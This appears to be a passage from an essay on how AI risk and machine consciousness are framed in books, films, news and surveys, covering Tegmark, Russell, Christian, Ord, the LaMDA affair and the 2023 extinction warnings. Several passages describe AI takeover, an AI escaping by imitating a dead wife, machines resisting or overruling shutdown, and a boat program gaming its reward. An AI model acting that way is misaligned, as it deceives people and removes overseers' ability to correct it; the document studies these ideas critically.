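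These are large numbers for lectures on AI safety, and they leave out some of the audience. For example, a public radio programme reused the talk, and its page, NPR Illinois' *Sam Harris* (2017), summed up the message as "not a question of if but when".

However, view counts don't show how many people watched or how much they saw. One person may watch several times, and others may leave before the part about ants. The counts also don't show whether anyone changed their mind. Comparing viewers with non-viewers would not settle that, because people who already worry about AI are more likely to click.

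### Tegmark's alternative to the robot

Max Tegmark, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, helped organise the open letter that the BBC's headline writers misrepresented in 2015. In *Life 3.0* (2017) he jokes that newspaper stories about armed, conscious, evil robots are useful because they summarise what his colleagues don't worry about.

Max Tegmark opens *Life 3.0* with a fictional story. The Omega Team, a secret group inside a large company, builds an AI called Prometheus that is very good at designing better AI. The team keeps it off the internet but gives it a copy of much of the web to learn from. Prometheus first earns money by doing small online jobs, then makes animated films and designs products for a network of companies that hide their owner. Later the team launches news channels, which win the public's trust before they start to push a political programme.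 By the end, the team in effect runs the world.

Prometheus does what its owners want throughout this version of the story, and no robot army appears. The danger is that a few people with an obedient machine could take over without asking anyone else. Later in the book, Tegmark considers how Prometheus might escape. In one variation, it wins over a widowed member of the team by imitating his dead wife.

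Tegmark then lists common myths with his corrections, including these:

| Myth | Tegmark's correction |
|---|---|
| AI will turn evil or conscious | The worry is that it will be competent and have goals that differ from ours |
| Robots are the main concern | A misaligned intelligence needs no body, only an internet connection |
| Machines can't have goals | A heat-seeking missile has one |
| AI can't control people | People control tigers by being cleverer |
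| Superintelligence is only years away | It is at least decades away, but making it safe could take that long |

The first two corrections describe what people like Bostrom are worried about, so a reader can accept them and still think the worry is foolish. The last is a forecast that events could prove wrong, unlike the point about missiles.

*Life 3.0* also describes a dozen possible long-term outcomes, from a peaceful utopia to human extinction, and discusses what people might like or dislike about each. It presents good futures in some detail, which is close to what Vicsek and Pinter later recommended for the imagination gap. Former president Barack Obama listed the book among his favourites for 2018.

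### Russell's off switch

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell says that the danger of AI lies in its competence, and that Hollywood's plots about conscious machines that hate people miss this. He blames what he calls the standard model of AI, in which engineers give a machine a fixed objective and the machine pursues it. Even a robot told only to fetch coffee would have a reason to protect itself, since "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

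Russell's alternative has three principles. The machine's only aim should be to satisfy human preferences, it should start out uncertain about what they are, and it should learn about them from what people do. This uncertainty gives the machine a reason to let people switch it off, as Russell shows with a small example.

A robot called Robbie is thinking of booking his owner, Harriet, into an expensive hotel. As far as he can tell, its value to her could be anything from −40 to +60, with every value equally likely.

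- If Robbie books the room immediately, the expected value is the average of the range, which is +10.
- If he switches himself off, the value is 0.
- If he explains the plan and lets Harriet decide, there is a 60% chance that she likes it, with an average value of +30, and a 40% chance that she switches him off, with a value of 0. The expected value is 0.6 × 30, or +18.

Robbie therefore does best by letting Harriet decide whether to switch him off. She would do so only if he were about to do something she doesn't want, and his goal is to avoid that too, so he lets her do it without having a special rule about obedience.

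The result depends on its assumptions, as Russell acknowledges. If Robbie were certain that Harriet would like the hotel, he would gain nothing by waiting for her. Harriet might also press the wrong button, which would block a good plan or let a bad one through. If she does this with probability *e*, regardless of the plan's value, the expected value of waiting falls to 18 − 26*e*. Once *e* exceeds about 31%, this is below the +10 that Robbie expects if he ignores her. A machine that thinks people are often confused would therefore have a reason to overrule them. Real people also disagree with one another and want things that harm them, which makes their preferences much harder to learn from behaviour than Harriet's.

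The claim that a machine might resist being switched off also appeared in the news and in TED talks. In June 2016 the BBC ran the headline "Google developing kill switch for AI" about *Safely Interruptible Agents*, a technical paper by Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of Bostrom's institute. In their example, a robot can sort boxes indoors or get a larger reward for fetching them from outside. People interrupt it whenever it goes out in the rain, so it may learn to stay indoors. Orseau and Armstrong were looking for ways to keep a machine from learning such lessons from interruptions.

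The table compares the headline, Bostrom's talk and Russell's book on the features of sensational and measured framing. The entries are one author's interpretation, which no second reader has checked.

| Feature | BBC headline | Bostrom's talk | Russell's book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated certainty | Takes the need for a switch for granted | "We should not be confident" of control | Resistance follows from a fixed objective, and uncertainty can remove it |
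| Vividness | "Kill" | The speaker pretends to choke himself | A robot fetches coffee |
| Conditions | None | The machine is superintelligent, or people depend on it | The machine has a fixed objective and can foresee being switched off |
| Objections | None | Raises "we'd just shut it off" and answers it | Answers several, and discusses human error |
| Action asked for | None | Solve the control problem in advance | Build machines that are unsure what people want |

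Bostrom's talk is more vivid than Russell's book but otherwise much closer to it than to the headline. He asks why chimpanzees never flicked the off switch to humanity, and answers that people can anticipate threats and plan around them, as a superintelligence could. The headline is less measured partly because it has no room for conditions. But Harris was also less measured than Bostrom, though he had almost as long to speak. He says there is "no brake to pull" on progress in AI, and compares the objection that superintelligence is far away to telling someone not to worry their "pretty little head". His more serious answer is that nobody knows how long it will take to learn to build such a machine safely, so a distant date is not reassuring by itself.

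### Mitchell's doubts and Christian's failures

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell was much less worried about superintelligence. Her *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans* (2019) begins with a meeting at Google in 2014, where her former teacher Douglas Hofstadter told a room of engineers that he was terrified. He feared that music, humour and thought might turn out to be a "bag of tricks" that was easy to mechanise, rather than that machines would rise up. None of the eight ideas in Cave and colleagues' survey quite covers this fear.

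Mitchell thought Hofstadter would not need to worry for a long time, because the machines of 2019 did not understand what they were doing. One of her students trained a program to tell whether a photograph contained an animal. It did well, but had partly learned to detect blurred backgrounds, which are common when a photographer focuses on an animal. Mitchell worried most that people would trust such brittle systems with too much.

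Mitchell answered Russell in an essay for the *New York Times* that year. She doubted that a machine could generally outthink people yet lack the common sense to see what they meant by an instruction. Bostrom would reply that a machine may understand what people want and still pursue something else. So the two sides disagree partly about whether a machine that understood human values would also share them. Some of Mitchell's evidence has dated. Her book uses sentences with ambiguous pronouns to show the limits of machine understanding, but within a few years language models could interpret most such sentences. People still disagree about whether that counts as understanding.

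Brian Christian's *The Alignment Problem* (2020) starts from failures that had already happened. In the 1990s, researchers trained programs to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. One program learned that asthma lowered the risk. Patients with asthma did die less often in the records, because doctors had sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home could have killed such patients. Another program, trained to play a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets, found a lagoon where the targets kept reappearing. Instead of finishing the race, it drove the boat in circles there, on fire and crashing into things.

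The boat has the same fault as the paperclip machine, since it pursued the score its makers had specified and ignored the race they cared about. Christian treats biased decisions and the long-term danger as parts of one problem. This counts against a strong form of the distraction hypothesis, that discussing one danger must crowd out the other, though it does not show which danger his readers remembered. His argument has a gap, because a boat that goes in circles shows that programmers can choose the wrong score, but not that a much more capable machine would be impossible to correct.

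Five Books' *Artificial Intelligence/AI Books*, a page of recommendations for general readers, still included the books by Russell and Christian in October 2026. Christian's was among the titles ChatGPT chose when the site interviewed it in 2025.

### Ord's one in ten

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimates a one in six chance of an existential catastrophe from all causes in the next hundred years. He puts the risk from unaligned AI at one in ten, compared with one in thirty for engineered pandemics and one in a thousand for nuclear war.

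Ord starts from what he takes to be the general view of experts, that AI has about a 50% chance of outperforming people at almost every task within a century. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he explained that he gives humanity an 80% chance of staying in charge of its future if that happens. Combining the 50% chance of such AI with the remaining 20% chance of losing control gives an overall risk of about 10%.

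Ord's estimate depends mostly on the second number, 20%, which is his own judgement. He cites a survey in which the median AI researcher, asked to assume that human-level AI would exist, gave a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. Replacing Ord's 20% with that figure would reduce his estimate of the risk to one in forty. He warns that each of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low, so by his own account the risk from AI could be from about 3% to 30%.

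Ord's "one in ten" is a measured way to describe the risk, because it states uncertainty and lets readers dispute each half of the estimate separately. It may also sound more scientific than it is, since nobody can check it against past cases as an insurer checks the risk of fire. Anyone who repeats the number without Ord's warning leaves out the most important thing he said about it.

### Twenty-five scholars

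In the summer of 2020, Chubb and colleagues interviewed 25 scholars in fields from computing to literature about the stories people commonly tell about AI. The interviewees described these stories as polarised. They said hopeful stories were too optimistic or gave AI magical powers, while negative ones showed either a spectacular takeover by a superintelligence or a threat to individuals, for instance to their jobs. They mentioned *The Terminator* most often, followed by HAL.

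Several of the recent books had tried to avoid this, but one interviewee thought they were part of the problem. This person said that Tegmark and Bostrom tell "wonderful stories", which make their subject easy to talk about, but that this doesn't make it the greatest risk. The interviewees disagreed about how likely superintelligence was, but agreed that the subject drew attention away from other things. They wanted more stories about ordinary uses of AI in farming, factories and postal sorting, though one conceded that many of these would be boring.

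Chubb and colleagues point out that they studied what these experts believed about the stories, not the stories themselves. When the experts said that superintelligence distracts the public, they were giving an informed opinion about how other people think. The interviewers may also have encouraged this opinion by asking which stories were dominant and which were missing, since the question assumed that some were.

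A few months earlier, Brewer and colleagues had asked members of the American public what first came to mind about AI. Most mentioned neither catastrophe nor social progress.

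## Machine consciousness in novels, films and the public mind

Near the end of *2001: A Space Odyssey*, HAL tells the astronaut disconnecting him that he is afraid and can feel his mind going. HAL has already killed everyone else aboard, so viewers may wonder whether he means it or is trying to save himself. The scene raises both the question of whether the machine feels anything and the question of whether it is dangerous.

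Writers on AI risk separate the question of whether a machine is conscious from whether it is dangerous because, as Bostrom argued, a machine can be dangerous without having any experiences. Storytellers have good reasons to link the two, since a character who wants nothing is hard to write and audiences can follow a rebellion more easily if the rebel has suffered. Čapek's robots revolt after a scientist makes some of them more like people, and Skynet attacks after it becomes self-aware. Someone who knows only such plots could easily conclude that a machine is harmless until it becomes conscious.

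### Machines seen from outside and from inside

Later writers were often more careful about what they let the audience know. The table compares six well-known novels, novellas and films.

| Work | Whose viewpoint | Does the audience learn that the machine feels? | Harm the machine does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philip K. Dick, *Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep?* (1968) | A bounty hunter and a lonely van driver | No, the evidence conflicts | The escaped androids have killed people |
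| Ted Chiang, *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* (2010) | Two people who raise digital creatures | Nearly, since the carers stop doubting it | None |
| Spike Jonze, *Her* (2013) | A man in love with his operating system | No, though her voice suggests it | A broken heart |
| Alex Garland, *Ex Machina* (2014) | Mostly the man who tests her | No, with one hint at the end | Helps to kill her maker and leaves the tester trapped |
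| Ian McEwan, *Machines Like Me* (2019) | The robot's owner | An expert in the story says so | Breaks a wrist and reports a crime |
| Kazuo Ishiguro, *Klara and the Sun* (2021) | The robot | Yes, because she describes her experiences | None |

Fiction does not always treat mach
ines that feel as a threat. The machines in two of the six works hurt nobody, and the one in *Her* causes only heartbreak. In Chiang's novella, people endanger the machines. His "digients" are software creatures that grow up slowly, like children, and depend on people for everything. The company that made them fails, their virtual world closes down, and another firm wants to copy them as sexual partners.

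Dick and Garland build their plots around tests. Dick's bounty hunter, Rick Deckard, asks suspects about cruelty to animals and measures their involuntary reactions, because androids supposedly lack empathy. But his superior warns him that some mentally ill people might fail too. One android sings Mozart beautifully, another snips the legs off a spider to see how many it needs, and a third, whose wife Deckard kills, cries out in anguish. Dick never narrates from an android's point of view, so readers, like Deckard, can judge the androids only by their behaviour.

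In *Ex Machina*, the programmer Caleb has to judge whether the robot Ava is conscious. Her maker later admits that the real test was whether she could persuade Caleb to help her escape. To pass, she has to predict Caleb's feelings, which she could do without having any of her own. The director, Alex Garland, gives one piece of evidence that she does have feelings, when Ava smiles as she leaves the house with nobody left to deceive.

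Film-makers also have to cast a person to play the machine. In *Her*, Scarlett Johansson voices Samantha, an operating system who wonders whether her feelings are only programming. At one point the hero asks Samantha why she takes a breath before she speaks when she doesn't need oxygen. But the audience hears a woman who does breathe and feel, and that may influence them more than anything in the script.

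First-person narration can make readers more or less willing to believe that a machine is conscious. Charlie, who narrates McEwan's *Machines Like Me*, buys a robot called Adam, quarrels with him and finally smashes his head with a hammer. Alan Turing, still alive in the novel's version of 1982, tells Charlie that Adam was sentient. Charlie has good reason to prefer to think that he broke an appliance, so readers cannot rely on him. Ishiguro's *Klara and the Sun* is narrated by the machine itself, a solar-powered companion for a sick girl. Klara's view of a room breaks up into boxes when she is confused, and she believes that the Sun can cure people. Readers may doubt that she understands the world, but they can hardly follow the book without assuming that she has a point of view.

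Readers of novels assume by convention that a first-person narrator has an inner life, but this does not show that machines have one. An author can write in the first person as anything, even a thermostat. The assumption mattered less when only people could write this way, but chatbots can now, on request, write a page in the style of Klara, the robot narrator of Kazuo Ishiguro's *Klara and the Sun*.

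### What is known about the stories' effect

No well-known experiment has compared people assigned to read or watch one of these six works with people who were not. Appel and colleagues' study of *Robot and Frank* measured willingness to use a care robot, and a few of Vicsek and Pinter's students mentioned films, including *Her*, as a source of hope. Neither result shows whether a story makes people think machines can feel. Pauketat's *2025 End of Year Summary* (2026) lists a project on the impact of AI narratives as under way at the Sentience Institute, an American research group.

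*Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023), the institute's survey of 1,099 American adults, found that keener science fiction fans trusted AI more, felt more positive about it and cared more about how people treat it. These correlations fit badly with the idea that the genre mainly teaches fear, but people who like robots may choose to read about them. The survey also found that people who were more worried about AI tended to care less about its welfare. The researchers suggest that warnings about AI could therefore reduce moral concern for it, but say that experiments would have to test this.

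In four experiments with 2,702 people, reported in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025), Pauketat, Shank and colleagues described an AI as autonomous (able to govern itself), sentient (able to sense and feel), both or neither. Autonomy increased the sense of threat more than sentience did, and the effect of sentience on threat was inconsistent. Sentience increased moral concern more than autonomy did.

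People who read that an AI was sentient also tended to assume that it was more autonomous. Reading that an AI was autonomous made people think it was more sentient too, but the effect was weaker. A film that persuades viewers that a robot feels may therefore also persuade them that it makes its own decisions, and the second belief may be the one that frightens them. This is a guess, because the participants read short descriptions with no plot, music or actors.

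A story that convinced people that machines are conscious would probably also lead them to give machines more moral standing. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) compares how people see the minds of various AIs and of other beings. People think AIs lack experience, meaning the capacity to feel, but the more of it they saw in an AI, the more moral standing they gave it.

### The engineer and the chatbot

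In the autumn of 2021, Google engineer Blake Lemoine began testing LaMDA, a language model the company had designed for conversation, for hateful or discriminatory language. Language models learn from a vast amount of human writing to predict what text should come next. Lemoine asked LaMDA about its rights and feelings and came to believe that it was sentient. He told the *Washington Post*, which published his story in June 2022, that if he hadn't known what it was, he would have thought it was a seven- or eight-year-old child who happened to know physics. He also said that discussing Asimov's Third Law with LaMDA had changed his mind about the law.

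Lemoine then published a long transcript in which LaMDA calls itself a person and compares being turned off to death. Like *Klara and the Sun*, it is a first-person account of a machine's inner life. But LaMDA had learned from human writing, which is full of people describing their feelings and very probably includes stories about robots describing theirs. A system trained to continue such text would probably produce moving answers whether or not it felt anything.

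Lemoine's questions also made those answers more likely. He told LaMDA he assumed it wanted more people at Google to know it was sentient, and asked whether this was true. He had also edited the transcript and combined several conversations. When the *Post*'s reporter asked LaMDA whether it thought of itself as a person, it said no. Lemoine said it had behaved like a robot because she had treated it like one. If he was right, LaMDA's claims to be a person depended on who was asking. The writer Janelle Shane made the same point by interviewing GPT-3, another language model, as if it were a squirrel, and GPT-3 described life as a squirrel.

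Google said its ethicists and technologists had reviewed the claim and found no evidence that LaMDA was sentient and plenty that it was not. It put Lemoine on paid leave for breaking confidentiality rules and dismissed him in July. Lemoine said he had reached his conclusion as a priest, not as a scientist.

Outside researchers mostly agreed with Google about LaMDA. *Deanthropomorphising NLP* examines the model against existing criteria for consciousness and treats Lemoine's claim as part of a wider habit among scholars and journalists of describing language models in human terms. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals*, a 2026 review, cites Lemoine as evidence that technical training does not keep people from mistaking fluent talk about feelings for actual feelings.

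The *Post*'s headline described Lemoine as the engineer "who thinks the company's AI has come to life". It attributed the belief to him, but the phrase "come to life" recalls *Frankenstein*. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola et al., 2025) reports that some of the articles that followed dismissed the claim as premature, while others criticised it as a distraction from more pressing risks. The latter criticism applied the distraction hypothesis to machine feelings instead of extinction. Few of the journalists who covered the story took Lemoine's side, but their coverage made him famous for a claim that almost no expert accepted.

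### How many people think AI is conscious?

*Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2024) reports the most quoted survey on the subject, in which Americans rated ChatGPT's capacity for conscious experience from 1 to 100. *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, for which Colombatto, Fleming and a colleague used the scale again, gives the wording of its ends as "clearly does not have conscious experiences" and "clearly has conscious experiences". In the first survey, a third of respondents chose 1. Colombatto and Fleming counted the other 67% as seeing some possibility of consciousness.

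That 67% includes people who answered 3 as well as people who answered 97. The University of Waterloo, where Colombatto works, nevertheless began its press release by saying that two-thirds of people think tools like ChatGPT "have some degree of consciousness". The headline of Live Science's *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'* omits any mention of possibility, much as newspaper headlines in 2014 dropped Musk's "probably", although here the university had already partly removed that qualification. *Do People Think ChatGPT Is Conscious?* reports a similar survey of 1,736 people in Poland, in which 74% attributed at least minimal consciousness to ChatGPT on the same 100-point scale.

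In the Sentience Institute's Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, people can answer "yes", "no" or "not sure" to the question of whether any existing robot or AI is sentient. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) reports that in 2023, 18.8% of American adults said yes, 42.2% said no and 39.0% were not sure. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) gives the results for late 2024. In May 2024, Dreksler and colleagues asked for probabilities from a representative sample of American adults and from researchers who had published at leading AI conferences.

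| Question | Respondents | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| How capable is ChatGPT of conscious experience, from 1 to 100? (Colombatto and Fleming) | 300 US residents | 67% above 1 |
| Do sentient robots or AIs exist? (AIMS, 2024) | 1,099 US adults | 17% yes, 45% no, 38% not sure |
| Are sentient robots or AIs possible? (AIMS, 2024) | The same adults | 35% yes, 25% no, 40% not sure |
| How likely is it that an AI has subjective experience now? (Dreksler and colleagues) | 825 US adults; 582 AI researchers | Median 5%; 1% |
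| ... by 2034? | The same groups | Median 30%; 25% |
| ... by 2100? | The same groups | Median 60%; 70% |

These figures are less contradictory than they look. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 5% chance that today's AI feels anything and a 60% chance that some AI will by 2100. On a scale from 1 to 100 she might choose 5, which would put her among the 67%. She would probably say no if asked whether sentient AI exists now, but would say it is more likely than not by the end of the century. A journalist could accurately quote different answers of hers to report that the public believes in conscious machines, rejects them or expects them.

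The questions also differ in wording. "Sentient" may make respondents think of pain and pleasure, or just of the robots in films. Dreksler and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by defining subjective experience for respondents as perceiving and feeling things from a point of view of one's own. They also asked some respondents to name a year instead of a probability. The median year by which the chance would reach 50% was 2050 for both the public and the researchers surveyed. Dreksler and colleagues consider these dates less reliable because those respondents could not answer "never". When asked directly, the median member of the public put the chance of "never" at 25%, and the median researcher put it at 10%.

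Researchers and the public gave similar forecasts, but they disagreed about whether some abilities require subjective experience and whether it would make an AI more dangerous. Most of the public thought that an AI would need subjective experience to work as a therapist or a judge, or to write a complex book. There was no ability on the list that most researchers thought required it. 59% of the public agreed that an AI with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than one without, compared with 46% of the researchers. The link between feeling and danger, familiar from fiction, is therefore common among researchers too, though the survey cannot show where either group got it.

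The AIMS figures also allow a rough check on the influence of the LaMDA affair. In 2021, before Lemoine's claim and ChatGPT, about 18% of respondents said that sentient AI already existed. The share was nearly the same in 2023 and 2024, although people came to see more mental abilities in AI between 2021 and 2023, according to Pauketat's summary. The series gives no sign that the affair persuaded large numbers of people, but without a control group it can't rule out that the publicity persuaded some while the experts' rebuttals dissuaded as many others.

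The evidence on whether using chatbots makes people see them as conscious is also mixed. Colombatto and Fleming found that people who used ChatGPT more were more likely to attribute some consciousness to it. In late 2024, however, the AIMS researchers put their questions to a second sample of 1,510 people recruited through Prolific, a survey website. In this sample, 64% had talked with a robot or an AI, compared with 29% of the main sample, yet only 11% thought that sentient AI existed. The Prolific users were also more educated and less religious, among other differences. Talking with a chatbot might still persuade an individual that it is conscious, but a population with more experience of chatbots is not necessarily more likely to believe this.

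### The popular argument about whether machines could feel

The neuroscientist Anil Seth has made the best-known popular case for doubting machine consciousness, in a 2017 TED talk and his book *Being You* (2021). He argues that people expect consciousness to arrive with intelligence because the two go together in humans. In his account, a brain's most basic job is to keep a body alive, and the most basic feelings are how it perceives and regulates that body's condition. A computer has no body to keep alive, so on this view making it more intelligent brings it no closer to feeling. Seth also doubts that what a brain does can be separated from what it is made of, in the way software can be separated from a laptop.

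The hardest objection for Seth to answer is an old thought experiment. Suppose surgeons replace one of your neurons with a chip that sends exactly the same signals, and you notice nothing. They continue until no neurons are left, and at every stage you behave as before and say you feel fine. If experience depends on living cells, yours must have faded or stopped along the way while you kept insisting that it hadn't. Seth answers that such a chip may be impossible, because a neuron's signals are closely linked to its chemistry and its own survival. If so, the experiment couldn't be done, but it would still be unclear how much of the chemistry matters.

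David Chalmers, the philosopher who named the "hard problem" of why brain activity comes with experience, is more open to conscious machines. In a 2022 lecture, which *Boston Review* published in 2023, he put the chance that the language models of the time were conscious at under 10%. They lacked several things that leading theories of consciousness require, such as senses, unified goals and a "global workspace" (a central system that makes information available to the rest of the mind). He thought one could reasonably give a 50% chance that engineers would build systems with all of these within a decade, and a 50% chance that such systems would be conscious, for a combined chance of 25%.

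The second number is the weak point because there are no past cases to estimate it from. A reader who agrees with Seth might put it at 5%, which would reduce the total to 2.5%. Part of Chalmers's list has since become less hypothetical. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), two neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory, discuss a report that a language model has an internal structure resembling the human workspace. They conclude that the model approximates the functional architecture of conscious processing but differs in important ways, including in its sense of self. A supporter of their theory may take this seriously, but Seth would still consider a machine with a workspace the wrong kind of thing to be conscious.

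The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel draws a bleaker conclusion from such disagreements in his 2026 book *AI and Consciousness*. He argues that the experts do not know, that society won't know either, and that "all is fog". He points out that Dehaene and two collaborators suggested as early as 2017 that a few adjustments could make self-driving cars conscious, so the idea is not obviously absurd.

In *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), the philosopher Jonathan Birch argues that where there is a realistic possibility that something can suffer, people should take proportionate precautions without waiting for proof. He would let panels of ordinary citizens decide which precautions are proportionate. Birch had earlier led a review for the British government of the evidence on sentience in octopuses, crabs and lobsters.

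Birch himself has described the problem with applying this to chatbots. A crab that tends its wound gives some evidence of pain because it can't be copying descriptions of pain, whereas a language model is trained on a great many of them and can imitate every sign that a panel might look for. That makes it hard to say when machine sentience becomes a realistic possibility, and protecting a machine that feels nothing could leave people considerably worse off. Dreksler and colleagues' respondents required much more confidence than Birch does. The median member of the public wanted to be 67% confident that an AI had subjective experience before giving it any moral consideration, and the median researcher 65%.

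People may not act on their stated thresholds, however. *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants could earn more money by harming an AI that they did not consider sentient. The paper presents the results as reluctance, and participants did forgo some money, but they still harmed the AI in about 1.8 of 3 rounds, or 60% of the time.

In an August 2025 essay, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, warned of "seemingly conscious AI", which would remember its users, speak with feeling and claim to have experiences. He thought companies could build it within two or three years from existing technology. He saw no evidence that current AI is conscious, but expected many people to believe that machines are and to demand rights for them, at the expense of people and animals who certainly do suffer. He called research on AI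 welfare "premature, and frankly dangerous", and wanted companies to design AI that does not present itself as a person.

Suleyman's critics reply that hiding the signs of consciousness doesn't settle whether a system is conscious. If a future system did suffer, it would be trained under the same design rules to deny this. *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (Fernandez, Kyosovska and colleagues, 2024) ranks wrongly denying consciousness as the worst outcome, because it could allow suffering on an enormous scale, and wrongly believing in it as the second worst. This ranking depends on how likely conscious AI is, as well as on how bad each mistake would be. If conscious AI is nearly impossible, the mistake people will actually make is the one Suleyman warns about, believing a system is conscious when it isn't. But research on AI welfare is one of the few ways to find out how likely conscious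 AI is, which weakens his case against doing that research now.

### What makes a chatbot seem conscious

Suleyman's forecast depends on what makes people see a mind in a machine, which researchers have begun to study. *AI and Consciousness* (Comșa, 2026) describes a recent study in which Kang and colleagues showed a small group of Koreans samples of conversation with a chatbot and asked how likely it was to be conscious. They examined eight features of the chatbot's replies, including empathy, logical reasoning and fluency. Participants rated the chatbot as much more likely to be conscious when its replies reflected on its own thinking or expressed emotion, and as less likely when they displayed knowledge.

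Comșa suggests that the last result may have occurred because the chatbots seemed so knowledgeable that they no longer sounded human. The participants judged other people's conversations, and their ratings might change after months of talking to the same chatbot themselves. The averages also hide disagreement, since the same feature made some people more likely to see consciousness and others less likely, according to *AI models as consciousness attributors*.

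Giving people a definition of AI may make them less likely to think of it as conscious. In a pilot survey of 250 people for the FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), some participants defined AI as a sentient, autonomous entity. Everyone then read one of five short definitions of AI as a way to find patterns in data. Two of these definitions reduced participants' focus on AI as sentient or conscious. One of the two stated that AI has no awareness or consciousness like a human's, so participants may have simply repeated it. The other did not mention consciousness, which makes its result more interesting, but the survey had no comparison group that read no definition.

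Companies can also change what the chatbot says. When Comșa asked Google's Gemini 3 Flash in March 2026 whether it was conscious, it answered no and added that it had no self behind the screen. Comșa thinks the answer very probably reflects how Google trained the model and tells us little about whether it is conscious. The paper recommends a more agnostic reply, in which the chatbot explains that its fluency is no evidence of consciousness and that scientists have not settled whether a machine could be conscious. This reply summarizes the science more fairly than a flat denial, but it also has the chatbot reflect on its own nature, which is one of the things that made Kang and colleagues' participants more inclined to see a mind.

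## The extinction warnings of 2023 and the experiments on them

On 22 March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT's release, the Future of Life Institute asked AI companies to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. Over the next ten weeks, some of the best-known people in the field warned that AI could end human life. Critics answered that these warnings distracted people from the harms AI was already causing. Both sides made claims about how the public would react, and researchers soon began to test those claims.

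### Ten weeks of warnings

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called for a halt to training any AI system more powerful than GPT-4, the language model OpenAI had released eight days earlier. Its signatories worried about present harms as well as distant ones. They asked first whether people should let machines spread propaganda and take over all the jobs, and then whether to build minds that might replace us. A footnote cites the popular books by Bostrom, Tegmark, Russell and Christian, along with a paper on the harms of language models by the linguist Emily Bender and others, although Bender soon became one of the sharpest critics of extinction warnings.

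Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatures a week later, including those of Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. By August 2026 there were 31,810. Signatures, like view counts, are poor evidence of persuasion.

Yudkowsky thought a six-month pause would fix nothing. In an essay for *Time* on 29 March, he called for an indefinite, worldwide ban on training large AI systems. He wanted governments to be willing to "destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", even at some risk of nuclear war. The essay came up at a White House press briefing.

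Yudkowsky's 2023 essay in *Time* is a good example of mixed framing. He writes that if the work continues "everyone will die", and mentions a girl called Nina who might not live. But he also states the drawbacks of his remedy more frankly than most campaigners. He gave a ten-minute TED talk the same year, *Will Superintelligent AI End the World?*, and later wrote a book on the subject with Nate Soares. Some of his admirers were blunter. The newsletter writer Coffey told readers to watch the talk if they wanted to save their families.

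In early May, Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Journalists often call him the "godfather of AI" for his work on the methods behind systems like ChatGPT, so critics could not dismiss him as a non-specialist, as they had Hawking and Musk. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), two professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, replied that people should recognise when "sci-fi is dressed up as science" and deal with the problems of today. However, a danger's resemblance to a film is not evidence for or against it.

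On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a 22-word statement calling for the world to treat "the risk of extinction from AI" as a priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. The statement has no vivid images. It also gives no probability of extinction, no explanation of how it might happen and no remedy, so people who disagreed about all three could sign it.

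*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), published the next day on the website of the teaching group fast.ai, argued that if the company heads among the signatories believed existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they should shut down their data centres at once. The argument is awkward for the company heads, but it doesn't address people who think the danger is further off and that making AI safe will take just as long, as Tegmark did in *Life 3.0*.

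### Half of the engineers

In 2023, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, who founded the Center for Humane Technology, gave a talk called "The AI Dilemma". Tristan Harris was already known for *The Social Dilemma*, a film about social media. According to The Singju Post's transcript of a later interview, the two based the talk on interviews with 100 leading people in AI that January, and gave it in New York, Washington and San Francisco. In April, Tristan Harris urged his followers to share a video of it.

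The speakers told their audience that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction from "our inability to control AI". According to The Singju Post's transcript, they compared this to boarding a plane when half of the engineers who built it say it has a 10% chance of crashing.

The figure came from the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* by the research group AI Impacts. The group contacted about 4,271 people who had published at two leading conferences, and 738 replied. Nirit Weiss-Blatt called the claim false in Techdirt's *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You*. She noted that only 162 people answered the question about control, and quoted Melanie Mitchell's finding that 81 people put the probability at 10% or higher.

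Harris and Raskin had the proportion right for the people who answered, 81 of 162, but they wrongly applied it to all AI researchers. The small number matters less than Weiss-Blatt suggests, because AI Impacts put the question to only some of its participants, and a random sample of 162 would usually come within eight percentage points of the true figure. A more serious problem is that five out of six people AI Impacts contacted never replied, and those who did may have been unusually interested in the subject.

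The speakers also simplified the question, which was about extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" caused by failing to control AI. A broader question in the same survey asked about that outcome from future AI advances of any kind. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* reports a median answer of 5% to the broader question and 10% to the one about control. These answers are inconsistent, since the broader question includes every catastrophe covered by the narrower one. The difference may be chance, or the mention of lost control may have made disaster easier to imagine. If the speakers had used the broader question, their plane analogy would have had half the engineers giving at least a 5% chance of a crash.

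The comparison with engineers is generous to AI experts, because people who build planes can learn from millions of earlier flights. AI Impacts concedes in its list of arguments and counterarguments about AI risk that most groups of experts have not demonstrated any skill at forecasting, and that none have demonstrated skill at forecasting speculative events more than five years away.

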